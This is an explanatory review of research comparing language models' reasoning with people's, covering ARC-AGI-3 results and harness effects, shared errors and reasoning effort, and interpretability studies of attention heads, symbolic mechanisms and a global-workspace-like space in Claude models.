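François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system learns something new. Each task in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. One hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must apply that rule to another grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the two people who tried the private tasks of the first version scored 97% and 98%, and each task in the second version was solved by at least two members of the public. The winning entry in a 2025 competition on the second version scored 24% at a cost of $0.20 per task. The competition strictly limited computing power, so this score is weak evidence of how well larger models would do.

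The third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games without instructions (Chollet, 2026). A player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what the goal is. People can solve all the games. When the test came out in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6 (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). Two newer models did no better at first. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% (ARC Prize, *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*).

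In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort, including these four:

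| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely quoted comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol mixed the two conditions.

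GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to GPT-6 Astra, came out on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that it scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and that ARC Prize confirmed the result. The article doesn't specify the harness, so the gain over GPT-6 Astra could be 0.1 or more than 37 percentage points.

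The failure on new games from early 2026 has therefore disappeared, at least for games of this kind. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra also needed fewer actions on 96% of levels than the median for people who completed them. ARC Prize had calculated these medians by testing about 500 members of the public, and had expected people to remain more efficient than AI. However, the measure counts only actions taken in the game, and a model can consider many possible actions before taking one.

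### What changed, and why the score doesn't reveal the method

Reinforcement learning may have taught models a more general way of working, in which they propose a rule, test it, notice a contradiction and try another. Next-word training gives a model written examples of people doing this but doesn't reward it for solving the problem. If the practice problems are varied enough, reinforcement learning could be another outer loop (learning across problems) that produces a better inner loop (learning within a problem), much as training on varied tasks did for small transformers.

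Higher spending alone doesn't explain the improvement. On the Standard harness, Astra's run without reasoning effort cost nearly twice as much as its run at maximum effort and scored much lower. A model that can solve a game finishes it sooner, so failing can cost more than succeeding. More reasoning before each move wasn't always necessary either. Without any reasoning effort, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort on the Standard harness. Both runs used the same trained model, so this comparison can't separate the effect of reasoning training from that of its other training.

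Much of the difference between the harnesses must come from what the model could keep from earlier turns. OpenAI had already reported that retaining reasoning and condensing conversations tripled GPT-5.6's scores. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with these settings. Some of the low scores from earlier in 2026 may therefore have reflected lost information as well as poor reasoning. The dispute over long puzzles involves the same difficulty of interpretation.

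Practice on similar games is another possible cause. ARC Prize withholds the games used for official scores, but it publishes others, and a developer could train a model on those or on thousands of imitations. A withheld game would then be a new example of a familiar type, like Raventós and colleagues' test functions. Outsiders can't tell how much of this happened. Perfect scores on games evidently don't guarantee equal gains elsewhere. TecStudio reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored no higher than its predecessor on a coding index, and relays user complaints that it repeats steps in loops on long everyday tasks.

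Systems can also reach the same score by different methods. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho, which scored 100% on the public games. Tycho can delegate planning to a program that simulates the game, after testing that program against observations. In another set-up, GPT-6 Astra wrote its own software for a maze game, first to find a route, then to handle combat and finally to predict how patrols would move. The people in ARC Prize's tests had no such tools.

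On the Standard harness, Astra took notes on objects, coordinates and rules in its own shorthand, including plans such as `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`. ARC Prize interprets these notes as compact symbolic models of the games. The notes are better evidence of Astra's method than its score is, because they show some intermediate steps. But part of the reasoning is hidden, and a written plan may not have determined the next move. To find out whether it did, researchers would have to alter the plan and see whether the moves change.

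## Whether models' reasoning errors and effort match people's

Far more methods lead to the right answer to a problem than to any particular mistake. Two calculators, for example, can agree on every sum but go wrong in different ways when damaged. Researchers therefore compare which problems people and language models get wrong. They also compare how long each works on a problem.

Shared errors don't necessarily show that people and models reason alike. A question with two options has only one wrong answer, so giving the same wrong answer means little unless people and models keep failing on the same questions. A badly worded question will also confuse almost any reader.

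### Believable conclusions

People are more likely to accept an argument as valid if they already believe its conclusion, a tendency psychologists call belief bias. For example, someone might argue that "all birds hatch from eggs; sparrows hatch from eggs; therefore sparrows are birds". All three statements are true, but the third doesn't follow from the other two. If "trout" replaces "sparrows", the premises are still true but the conclusion is false. People are more likely to accept the sparrow version because they already believe that sparrows are birds. Belief bias is a content effect, meaning that the subject matter of a problem changes how well people handle its logic.

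*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues, 2022; final version 2024) tested people and models on three kinds of problem, varying the content within each kind but keeping the logical form the same. On simple inferences both were fairly reliable, and content had only a modest influence. On syllogisms like the one above, a believable conclusion biased both. The third kind was the Wason selection task, in which four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the solver has to choose which to turn over to test the rule "if a card has an A on one side, it has a 4 on the other". The right choice is A and 7, but most people miss the 7. People do much better with a realistic rule, such as a minimum age for drinking beer, and the models also improved.

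A model could acquire belief bias without reasoning as people do. Most text contains more true sentences than false ones, so next-word training makes "sparrows are birds" more probable than "trout are birds" after almost any premises. A person who accepts the sparrow argument may instead not have checked whether its conclusion follows from its premises.

Some models lack other human biases. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (2023) reports that such biases appeared in OpenAI's GPT models and then disappeared in ChatGPT. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* examined judgments about an effect with two possible causes, such as a wet lawn that could be due to rain or a sprinkler. Someone who sees the wet lawn and then learns that the sprinkler was on should think rain less likely than before, but people typically lower their estimate too little.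 They also tend to treat independent causes as connected. Most of the models showed neither bias and followed the stated rules more strictly. People seemed to allow for causes that the problem didn't mention, which is often sensible outside an experiment.

### Analogies in altered alphabets

Researchers have argued for several years about whether models solve analogies as people do. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2023) compared GPT-3 with people on several kinds of analogy. In one kind, "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", so "i j k l" should change to "i j k m". GPT-3 did as well as people or better in most settings, without training on the task. Webb and colleagues concluded that a general ability to reason by analogy had emerged from training on text.

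Critics replied that the ordinary alphabet is extremely common in training text. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, tried a made-up alphabet and larger gaps between letters, and found that GPT-3 failed on simple variations that people still solved. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested people and several GPT models on alphabets with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place, and on alphabets of symbols. Here is an item of this kind, with only "e" and "m" swapped:

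```
Alphabet: a b c d m f g h i j k l e n o p q r s t u v w x y z
a b c d -> a b c m
i j k l -> ?
```

The answer is "i j k e" because "e" now follows "l", but a solver who uses the ordinary alphabet will answer "i j k m". On simple problems, people remained accurate when the alphabet changed, while the GPT models became much less accurate. On problems that required several changes at once, both did badly even with the ordinary alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell also tested analogies between stories, where the order of the answer options affected the models' choices but not people's.

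Webb, Holyoak and Lu answered the first of these criticisms in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, circulated in 2024 and published in 2025. They argued that an altered alphabet tests more than analogy, because the solver also has to find each letter's position in an unfamiliar list, and language models of that period were poor at counting. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it solved the altered problems about as well as people did.

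This is good evidence that GPT-4 could find the relation between the strings, since it had to work out what the code should do. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4 solved these problems the way people do, because the model apparently had most trouble finding the next letter in a printed list, which is the easy part for a person. These results also come from models from 2024 and earlier. Given the recent gains on unfamiliar games, a swapped alphabet is unlikely to make the best current models fail.

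### Ciphers with improbable messages

A shift cipher hides a message with the kind of letter shift that Zhao and colleagues taught their small models. The steps for decoding it are the same whatever the message is, but McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, found that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the hidden text was a probable sequence of words and only 13% when it was improbable. Models also did better with common shifts than with rare ones. A shift of 13 is common in training text because people on internet forums use it to hide spoilers (*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, 2024).

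A person who decodes letter by letter with a pencil has no reason to make this kind of error. A hurried person might guess a likely word from its first few letters, so the difference is probably one of degree. The difference is also inferred from what the task requires rather than from a direct comparison with people.

Writing out intermediate steps helped GPT-4, but its accuracy in *Deciphering the Factors* still ranged from 26% to 70% depending on how probable the answer was. Errors also became more common as the number of steps grew, as in the Tower of Hanoi. The paper argues that the model partly reasons and partly relies on memory and on what is likely.

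Later in 2024, McCoy and others repeated tests of this kind on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It was much more accurate than earlier models, especially on rare versions of common tasks, but it still did better and used fewer reasoning tokens when the answer was probable. The length of a model's reasoning therefore depends partly on how familiar the text is, which complicates any comparison with the time people take.

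### Everyday scenarios

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, looked for errors that models and people share when reasoning about ordinary situations. They wrote 433 short prompts about objects, movements and directions, each with a blank and two options. Some prompts asked for the outcome of an action and others for its cause. They gave the prompts to 46 language models and to 142 people, who each answered 55.

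People were right 71% of the time. The table compares their accuracy on eight of the eleven kinds of scenario with the margin by which gemma-4-12b, a small open model from Google, favoured the correct option. A negative margin means the model favoured the wrong one.

| What the scenario tests | Example, with the correct answer | People's accuracy | Model's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object's state changes | Ali pours water into an empty cup. The cup is wet. | 92% | 15.7 |
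| An object's position changes | Ali tilts the right side of a seesaw down. The left side goes up. | 88% | 12.0 |
| An object's state stays the same | An empty glass is on the table. Ali fills the sink. The glass is dry. | 79% | 2.7 |
| Front and back, distant places | Ali faces away from Chicago and turns 180 degrees. Chicago is in front. | 75% | 4.5 |
| An object's position stays the same | Ali is behind a statue and turns around. Ali is still behind it. | 70% | −1.0 |
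| Front and back, nearby objects | A painting is to Ali's left. Ali turns left. The painting is in front. | 67% | 1.3 |
| Compass directions, distant places | Chicago is north of Ali. Ali turns around. Chicago is still north. | 64% | −2.5 |
| Compass directions, nearby objects | A painting is north of Ali. Ali turns around. The painting is still north. | 58% | −7.3 |

People's accuracy and the model's margin had a correlation of 0.89 across the eleven kinds of scenario, with questions about causes and outcomes counted separately. This figure is at the high end because Studdiford and Lupyan feature gemma-4-12b, the model that matched people best. But many models made similar errors, and their answers still predicted people's accuracy on individual prompts after allowing for how common the wording was.

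Carelessness doesn't explain the human errors. In a second group of 70 people, those who answered a prompt wrongly the first time had 3.8 times the odds of answering it wrongly again later, and some people wrote justifications for their mistakes. In further prompts, changing a single noun sharply changed people's answers. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people said that the coffee would get colder. When the prompt had stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1% said that the stew would get colder.

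Accuracy below 1% on a two-option question suggests that people interpreted the stew prompt differently from the researchers. Readers normally assume that a writer mentions a detail for a reason, and someone who turns on a stove near a stew is probably about to heat it. If so, people and models may share habits of interpretation, learned from ordinary language, more than errors about heat. Such habits wouldn't explain why so many people think a painting moves from north to south when they turn around.

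More capable models resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was right 90% of the time and GPT-5.2 87%, and both avoided many of the mistakes people made. Gemma-4-12b, the closest match to people, was right only 61% of the time.

### Disabling the parts that respond to content

Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the cause of the human-like errors inside the models. For each prompt, they wrote three variants that changed the relation and therefore the answer, such as "south" for "north", and three that changed only incidental content, such as "mountain" for "painting". They estimated how much each attention head would affect the output if its activity on the original prompt were replaced with its activity on a variant. In symbols, the effect is

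$$\Delta=\mathrm{LD}(p)-\mathrm{LD}(p\mid h\leftarrow h')$$

where $p$ is the original prompt, $\mathrm{LD}$ is the model's score for the correct option minus its score for the wrong one, and $h\leftarrow h'$ means that activity from the variant replaces the head's normal activity. Heads for which a change of relation mattered more counted as abstraction-sensitive, and heads for which a change of content mattered more counted as content-sensitive. (The paper sometimes calls these heads "neurons".)

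Studdiford and Lupyan then ablated selected heads by setting their output to zero. Disabling even a few of the most content-sensitive heads sharply weakened the match between gemma-4-12b and people. Disabling abstraction-sensitive heads weakened it less than disabling heads at random. The pattern also held on average across 15 models. Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that the models resemble people because the models match patterns, and that people probably rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning too. They don't deny that either people or the models can form abstract models of a situation.

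The ablation is better evidence than a correlation, but it has weaknesses. Disabling content-sensitive heads also reduced the models' accuracy more than disabling random heads did, so part of the lost resemblance may come from general damage. The content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, where damage affects all later layers, while the random heads came from anywhere in the network. The researchers got the same result when they repeated the ablation on prompts that differed only in content, such as coffee and stew, but heads that ignore content could hardly have produced the differences between those prompts.

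A more general objection is that these errors may reflect performance, what a system does on a given occasion, rather than competence, the knowledge it has. People may know that turning around doesn't move Chicago but fail to apply that knowledge because their time, attention or memory is limited. Studdiford and Lupyan reply that lapses would be irregular, whereas these errors recur and can be predicted from a model's responses. This rules out random lapses but not systematic ones, since a limit on memory or attention could cause the same error every time. Studdiford and Lupyan also acknowledge that people can step back and recognise their mistakes, which suggests that they have the relevant knowledge.

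The ablation can't settle how people reason, because the researchers disabled attention heads only in the models. Their evidence about human reasoning is behavioural, and the subtitle's claim of "shared mechanisms" goes beyond that evidence. A close match in behaviour leaves open which method people use, as it does with Centaur's accurate predictions of human choices.

### Response times and the length of reasoning

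*The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (De Varda and colleagues, 2025) compared the time people took to answer with the length of reasoning models' chains of thought on seven kinds of problem. Problems that took people longer also led to longer reasoning in the models. Arithmetic required the least from both people and models, and the coloured-grid ARC puzzles required the most, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*. The correlation for DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.57 within each kind of problem and reached 0.97 across the kinds, as Hu and Wang (2026) report in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*.

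The 0.97 correlation is less impressive than it looks, because it compares only seven averages and a grid puzzle takes far more work than a sum. The correlation within each kind of problem is more informative, but it could also arise because the same problems are harder for both people and models. Adding three numbers takes more steps than adding two by almost any method, so people's response times and the length of models' reasoning will both increase even if their steps have nothing in common.

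Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, tried to rule out simpler cues to difficulty, such as item length, as the reason people and models spend more effort on the same problems. He asked 120 people to choose which of two explanations better connected the beginning and end of a short story, using 160 stories in all. Longer items took people longer to read, and item length correlated with response time at 0.67. After he allowed for item length, people's response times still correlated with the length of the models' reasoning, at between 0.23 and 0.55 for seven reasoning models. The correlation was 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the same reasoning training, but this difference could be due to chance.

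People also tended to make errors on the same items as DeepSeek-R1. They were right on 82.5% of the items it got right and 47.8% of those it got wrong. Arthur takes this as a sign that the models reason about the problems rather than recall the answers. But people did no better than chance on the items DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, so some of those items may not have had a clearly better explanation.

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, also found that training for reasoning made only a modest difference. On six of the original tasks, the average correlation was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.56 for V3. For smaller models trained to imitate R1's written reasoning, it fell from 0.53 before that training to 0.34. So even when people and models find the same problems hard, their effort won't necessarily match. A model must also adjust the length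 of its reasoning to the problem, and the smaller models had learned to write long reasoning but not when to use it.

Critics of the original study argued that a model's written reasoning may not reflect its underlying computation, and that similar behaviour doesn't imply a similar algorithm. De Varda and colleagues replied that their claim is about the demands of the problems and a sensible response to them, not the algorithm. Hu and Wang looked for a more detailed match in arithmetic. People were reliably slower when a sum written in digits required carrying, but not when the sum was written in words. The larger of two OpenAI models showed the same pattern in the length of its reasoning. This is closer to evidence about the algorithm, although the effect of carrying may not differ between digits and words just because it was clear only for digits.

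The overall correlation hides a difference between people and models that appears when attempts at the same problem are compared. Wang (2026) reanalysed the data on ARC puzzles in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*. On the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, and some failures ended after only a few edits to the grid. The models wrote more when they failed. Intuitive reasoning problems showed a similar difference, but the results for relational reasoning depended on how Wang set up the comparison.

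People apparently give up on some hard puzzles early, while models continue without making progress. If so, both respond to difficulty but differ in how they decide whether to keep working. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) found a related difference in decisions under uncertainty. Longer reasoning made models more like people in how they drew conclusions from evidence, but a gap remained in how they gathered it. Wang's data include only one attempt per model at each puzzle, so his result compares different models rather than successes and failures of the same model. Running each model many times on the same puzzles would allow that second comparison and provide a direct test.

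## Interventions inside language models: which components do the learning and reasoning

Accuracy, errors and the length of written reasoning are indirect evidence of how a language model reaches an answer. Researchers get more direct evidence by changing a model's internal activity and observing how its output changes. Most of these experiments use ablation, activation patching or both.

### Ablation and patching on one example

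Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, illustrate patching with two prompts like these:

```
Intact:     hot -> cold,    big -> small,    clean ->
Scrambled:  house -> cold,  eagle -> small,  clean ->
```

Suppose a model gives "dirty" a probability of 80% after the intact prompt and 2% after the scrambled one. Researchers can ablate an attention head, as Studdiford and Lupyan did, by running the intact prompt again with that head's output set to zero. If the probability of "dirty" falls to 30%, the model was relying on the head. They also disable other heads for comparison, because damage almost anywhere can make a model worse. If the probability doesn't change, the head may still normally contribute, since other heads sometimes compensate for a missing one.

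Patching adds something instead of removing it:

1. Run the intact prompt and save the head's output at the last position.
2. Run the scrambled prompt and record the probability of "dirty".
3. Run the scrambled prompt again, with the saved output in place of the head's own.

If the probability rises from 2% to 22%, the head's effect is 20 percentage points. Researchers usually average the saved output over many intact prompts with different words, so the average contains mostly information about the task. The scrambled prompt contains no pairs of opposites, so the information that the task involves opposites must have come from the patch.

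Ablation tests whether a model needs a component. Patching tests whether the component's output is enough to change the answer.

### Induction heads

Suppose a text begins "The cat sat on the mat" and later repeats "The cat". A model can predict "sat" with two attention heads in different layers. At "sat", the earlier head attends to the previous word and adds the information "comes after *cat*" to the vector there. At the second "cat", the later head produces a query for a position that comes after "cat". The key at "sat" matches, so the head copies "sat" to the output. The same steps then give "on", "the" and "mat".

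The later head is an induction head, like the one Singh and colleagues found in their small network trained on labelled drawings. Given the sequence "A B ... A", it predicts "B". A and B can be any tokens, even two that never appeared together in training, so the circuit works outside the training distribution in a limited sense. Some researchers have compared it with human memory.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argue in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads play a major part in in-context learning generally, including in large models and in tasks other than literal copying. Their evidence is causal for small attention-only transformers but mainly correlational for larger models.

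Later ablations support a large role for induction heads in some tasks. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports ablations in three language models that were learning to predict artificial token sequences. Disabling every induction head reduced the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance performance. The model with 3 billion weights became much worse but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of other heads had little or no effect.

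The share of in-context learning that these heads explain depends on the task. Literal copying can't solve the antonym prompt, for instance, because the answer, "dirty", doesn't appear in it. The model has to work out the relation between the words in each pair and apply it to a new word.

### Heads that carry the task

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, used patching to look for components that carry such a relation, and found that a small number of attention heads did so across a wide range of tasks. They call the sum of these heads' outputs a function vector. When they added a function vector to a model's activity on a prompt without examples, or on ordinary prose, the model still carried out the task. To some extent, they could also combine two tasks into a more complex one by adding their vectors.

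A function vector for "opposite" seems to depend on the format of the prompt as well as on the concept. Opiełka and colleagues tested seven relations, including antonyms, synonyms and plurals, and presented each as open-ended word pairs in English, as open-ended word pairs in another language and as multiple-choice questions. In four open models with between 7 and 72 billion weights, the function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts for the same relation were nearly orthogonal, meaning that they had almost nothing in common.

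They then searched for heads that do represent a relation in the same way across formats. They measured how similar each head's outputs were for every pair of 1,050 prompts, and gave a head a high score if prompts with the same relation produced similar outputs whatever the format. The sum of the outputs of the highest-scoring heads is a concept vector. The highest-scoring heads were almost entirely different from the function vector heads, although both kinds were in similar layers. In the largest Llama model, the two top-20 lists had no heads in common.

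The researchers compared the effects of the two kinds of vector using prompts that mixed antonyms with English–French translations. After "salty", this Llama model gave the beginning of the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" only 2%. The table shows which token gained most when the researchers added an antonym vector taken from each format.

| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
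|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet", up 56 points | "sweet", up 49 points |
| French word pairs | "su", the start of a French word, up 31 points | "sweet", up 54 points |
| Multiple-choice questions | An opening bracket, up 53 points | "sweet", up 35 points |

The function vector carried the format along with the relation. The bracket, for example, is how an answer begins in the multiple-choice prompts.

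But concept vectors had little effect when the prompt contained no examples of the relation, so they could strengthen a task that was already present but not start one. When patching between formats, the function vector heads were also still the main influence on the answer. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that the models form abstract representations of relations but mostly rely on other, more format-specific components to solve these tasks. Concept heads might detect the relation and pass it to the function vector heads, or they might be a backup that the model seldom needs.

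A model may represent a relation much as a person does, but in attention heads that hardly affect its answer, so inferring a mechanism from similar representations is risky. The same problem arises in comparisons with brain activity, and some researchers have tested for it by ablating the heads whose activity most resembles the brain's.

### A mechanism for abstract patterns

Some patterns depend only on which items are the same. In "cat dog cat, pen cup pen, sun map", the next word should be "sun", because the third word in each group repeats the first (ABA). In an ABB pattern, it would repeat the second. Because such rules apply to any words or sounds, psychologists have used them to argue that people, including seven-month-old infants, process symbols.

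Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied how Llama3-70B solves these problems. They used randomly chosen tokens, so familiar word associations couldn't help. After two complete examples, the model was right 95% of the time. They propose that it works in three stages:

1. **Words become variables.** In early layers, "symbol abstraction heads" compare the last word of each example with the earlier ones. At the second "cat", they find the first "cat" and pass on its position in the example, so the word acquires the role A.
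2. **The pattern applies to the variables.** In middle layers, "symbolic induction heads" look back at the last item of each complete example, find the role A both times, and predict that A comes next.
3. **The variable becomes a word.** In later layers, "retrieval heads" find the word with the role A in the unfinished example and copy "sun" to the output.

To test whether a head carries a role or a particular word, the researchers needed two prompts with the same answer but different roles. The ABB prompt "Dog cat cat, cup pen pen, map sun" also continues with "sun", but here "sun" is the second word of its example rather than the first. Patching a head's activity from this prompt into the ABA prompt should leave the answer unchanged if the head carries the word "sun", but change it to "map" if the head carries the role "second word". Patches in the early and middle layers pushed the model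 towards "map".

They identified the retrieval heads with another pair of prompts, which followed the same rule but had the last two words in reverse order. The attention patterns of all three kinds of head also matched the proposal. Ablating the highest-scoring heads of any one kind quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. With low-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to ablate almost every head to get the same result.

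The symbolic induction heads differ from ordinary induction heads, since the scores for the two roles had a correlation of only 0.13 across heads. They overlap much more with the function vector heads, with a correlation of 0.82. This suggests that in some tasks a model might construct a function vector by finding a pattern in the roles of the words. Yang and colleagues used only one prompt format, so their tests could not detect the dependence on format that Opiełka and colleagues found.

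### Can neural networks manipulate symbols?

The three-stage mechanism is strong evidence that a neural network can handle variables without machinery for symbols built in by its designers. Nobody programmed Llama3-70B with roles A and B, but patching shows that its answers depend on something very like them. The mechanism also counts against the view that language models only retrieve stored patterns of words.

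Fodor and Pylyshyn's older argument that human thought requires symbol processing survives in part. Yang and colleagues see their result as support for the idea that abstract reasoning needs symbol processing in some form. The remaining disagreement is about whether it must be innate or can be learned. Transformers do have some relevant structure built in. Attention compares items by design, and it keeps the keys used to find information separate from the values it retrieves, much as a computer separates a memory address from its contents. A follow-up paper, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), examines how training produces the symbolic mechanism.

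The evidence in the 2025 paper comes from one model and two rules about three items, and each patching test used 20 prompts that the model had answered correctly. Symbol systems can also place one rule inside another, which ABA patterns don't require. The variables weren't perfectly abstract, because the heads' outputs still contained traces of the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this might explain content effects such as belief bias, and that the human brain might also process symbols only approximately. The hypothesis is reasonable, but they didn't test it in people or brains.

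### Tracing an intermediate fact and an addition

Circuit tracing, a method from Anthropic, produces a diagram of the internal features that influenced one of a model's answers. A feature is a pattern of activity that stands for something, such as a place or a grammatical role. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models.

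One of their prompts asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers found an intermediate step inside the model that represented Texas, and they could manipulate that step. The model had apparently worked out internally that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, rather than relying on a stored link from Dallas to Austin.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 didn't match the computation the researchers traced. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the units, carrying the one and adding the tens. Training text contains many explanations of that method, so the model could have learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it.

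Other models also add in ways that schools don't teach. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. They propose that the models combine the helices for two numbers to get the helix for the sum, which they call the "Clock" algorithm. This is similar to turning a dial numbered 0 to 9. Starting at 0, turning it 6 steps and then 9 more leaves it at 5, the last digit of 15.

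People's explanations of their own thinking can be wrong too. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) compares the behaviour in the addition example, but not its cause, with choice blindness, in which people fail to notice a mismatch between what they chose and what they received.

### A global workspace?

Global workspace theory tries to explain how some information in the brain becomes conscious. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that the brain has many specialised processors, such as those for vision and movement, that work in parallel and mostly without awareness. In his theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that makes it available to all of them. A person can then talk about it, keep it in mind and reason with it. In the version developed by Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and Jean-Pierre Changeux, neurons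 with long connections across the brain provide the workspace.

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reported that Claude models have something with similar functions. They looked for internal activity that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the vector at one layer would affect the final layer's vectors:

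$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $t'$ is the same position or a later one. The average covers many positions in 1,000 prompts, so it reflects the model's general readiness to use a word rather than its readiness in one particular text. This gives a direction in the model's activity for each token in its vocabulary. The researchers define J-space as the activity that a few of these directions can account for, which is at most 10% of the variation in any layer.

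They then tested, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5, for five properties that conscious information has in people. In several tests, they swapped one concept for another in the J-space and left the rest of the model's activity alone.

| Property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It can be reported | Ask the model to think of a sport, then swap soccer for rugby | The model says "Rugby" |
| It can be held in mind on request | Ask the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence | "Nine" and then "seven" appear in the J-space but not in the text |
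| It supports reasoning | Ask how many legs the animal that spins webs has, then swap spider for ant | The answer changes from 8 to 6 |
| Many processes can use it | Swap France for China in questions about capital, language and continent | All the answers change to fit China |
| Routine processing can do without it | Swap Spanish for French while the model works with a Spanish passage | The model says the passage is French but continues it in Spanish |

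The individual examples worked better than some of the larger tests. Swaps changed the answer as intended in 70% of 50 two-step questions. In the test of many different uses, only 76 of 192 swaps (40%) succeeded, or 101 (53%) when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. Failures were most common for concepts that were weakly present in the J-space before the swap, such as small numbers.

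Swapping the animals took effect at an earlier stage of processing than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model first identified the animal and then used it to find the answer. Without that evidence, the spider result might only show that the direction for "spider" already contains some of the answer "8".

Gurnee and colleagues also ablated the ten most active J-space directions at each position, sparing those for words the model was about to produce. In the strongest version, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, while scores on multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification hardly changed. Ablation reduced performance on arithmetic problems much less when the model wrote out a chain of thought. The model probably used the written steps for some of the computation it would otherwise have done in the J-space.

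These are much better tests than a correlation, but two of the five properties are less independent than they look. The researchers chose the directions for their effect on words, so some connection with verbal report was inevitable. They also suggest that independence from the J-space could define which tasks are automatic for a model, which would make the finding that automatic tasks don't need the J-space true by definition. The results on reasoning and on use by many processes don't have this problem.

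### What the model lacks

Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that Claude has the full architecture described by global workspace theory. They found no clearly separate processors competing to enter the workspace, and information moves forward through the layers instead of circulating in loops as it does in the brain. The Jacobian lens detects only concepts with a single-token name, and it shows which concepts are active but not how the model relates them. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience.

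Dehaene and Naccache see close parallels with their theory and call the discovery a landmark. They are experts on the theory but have a stake in it, and they discussed the work with Anthropic's team while it was in progress. Several of their objections led to new experiments. One concerned ignition, in which information enters the human workspace suddenly, either all at once or not at all. When the researchers gave Claude an artificial blend of two country names, early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the model, the activity settled sharply on one country. Dehaene and Naccache still think ignition has not been fully demonstrated.

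It is also unclear whether the J-space's capacity limits resemble those of human working memory, which can typically hold three or four items. The J-space can contain about 25 active words, but many of them describe the same idea. When Claude read lists of unrelated words, only about six were in the J-space at once across all the layers, and one or two in any single layer. Claude also did somewhat worse at arithmetic when asked to keep a concept in mind at the same time, as expected if the workspace is limited.

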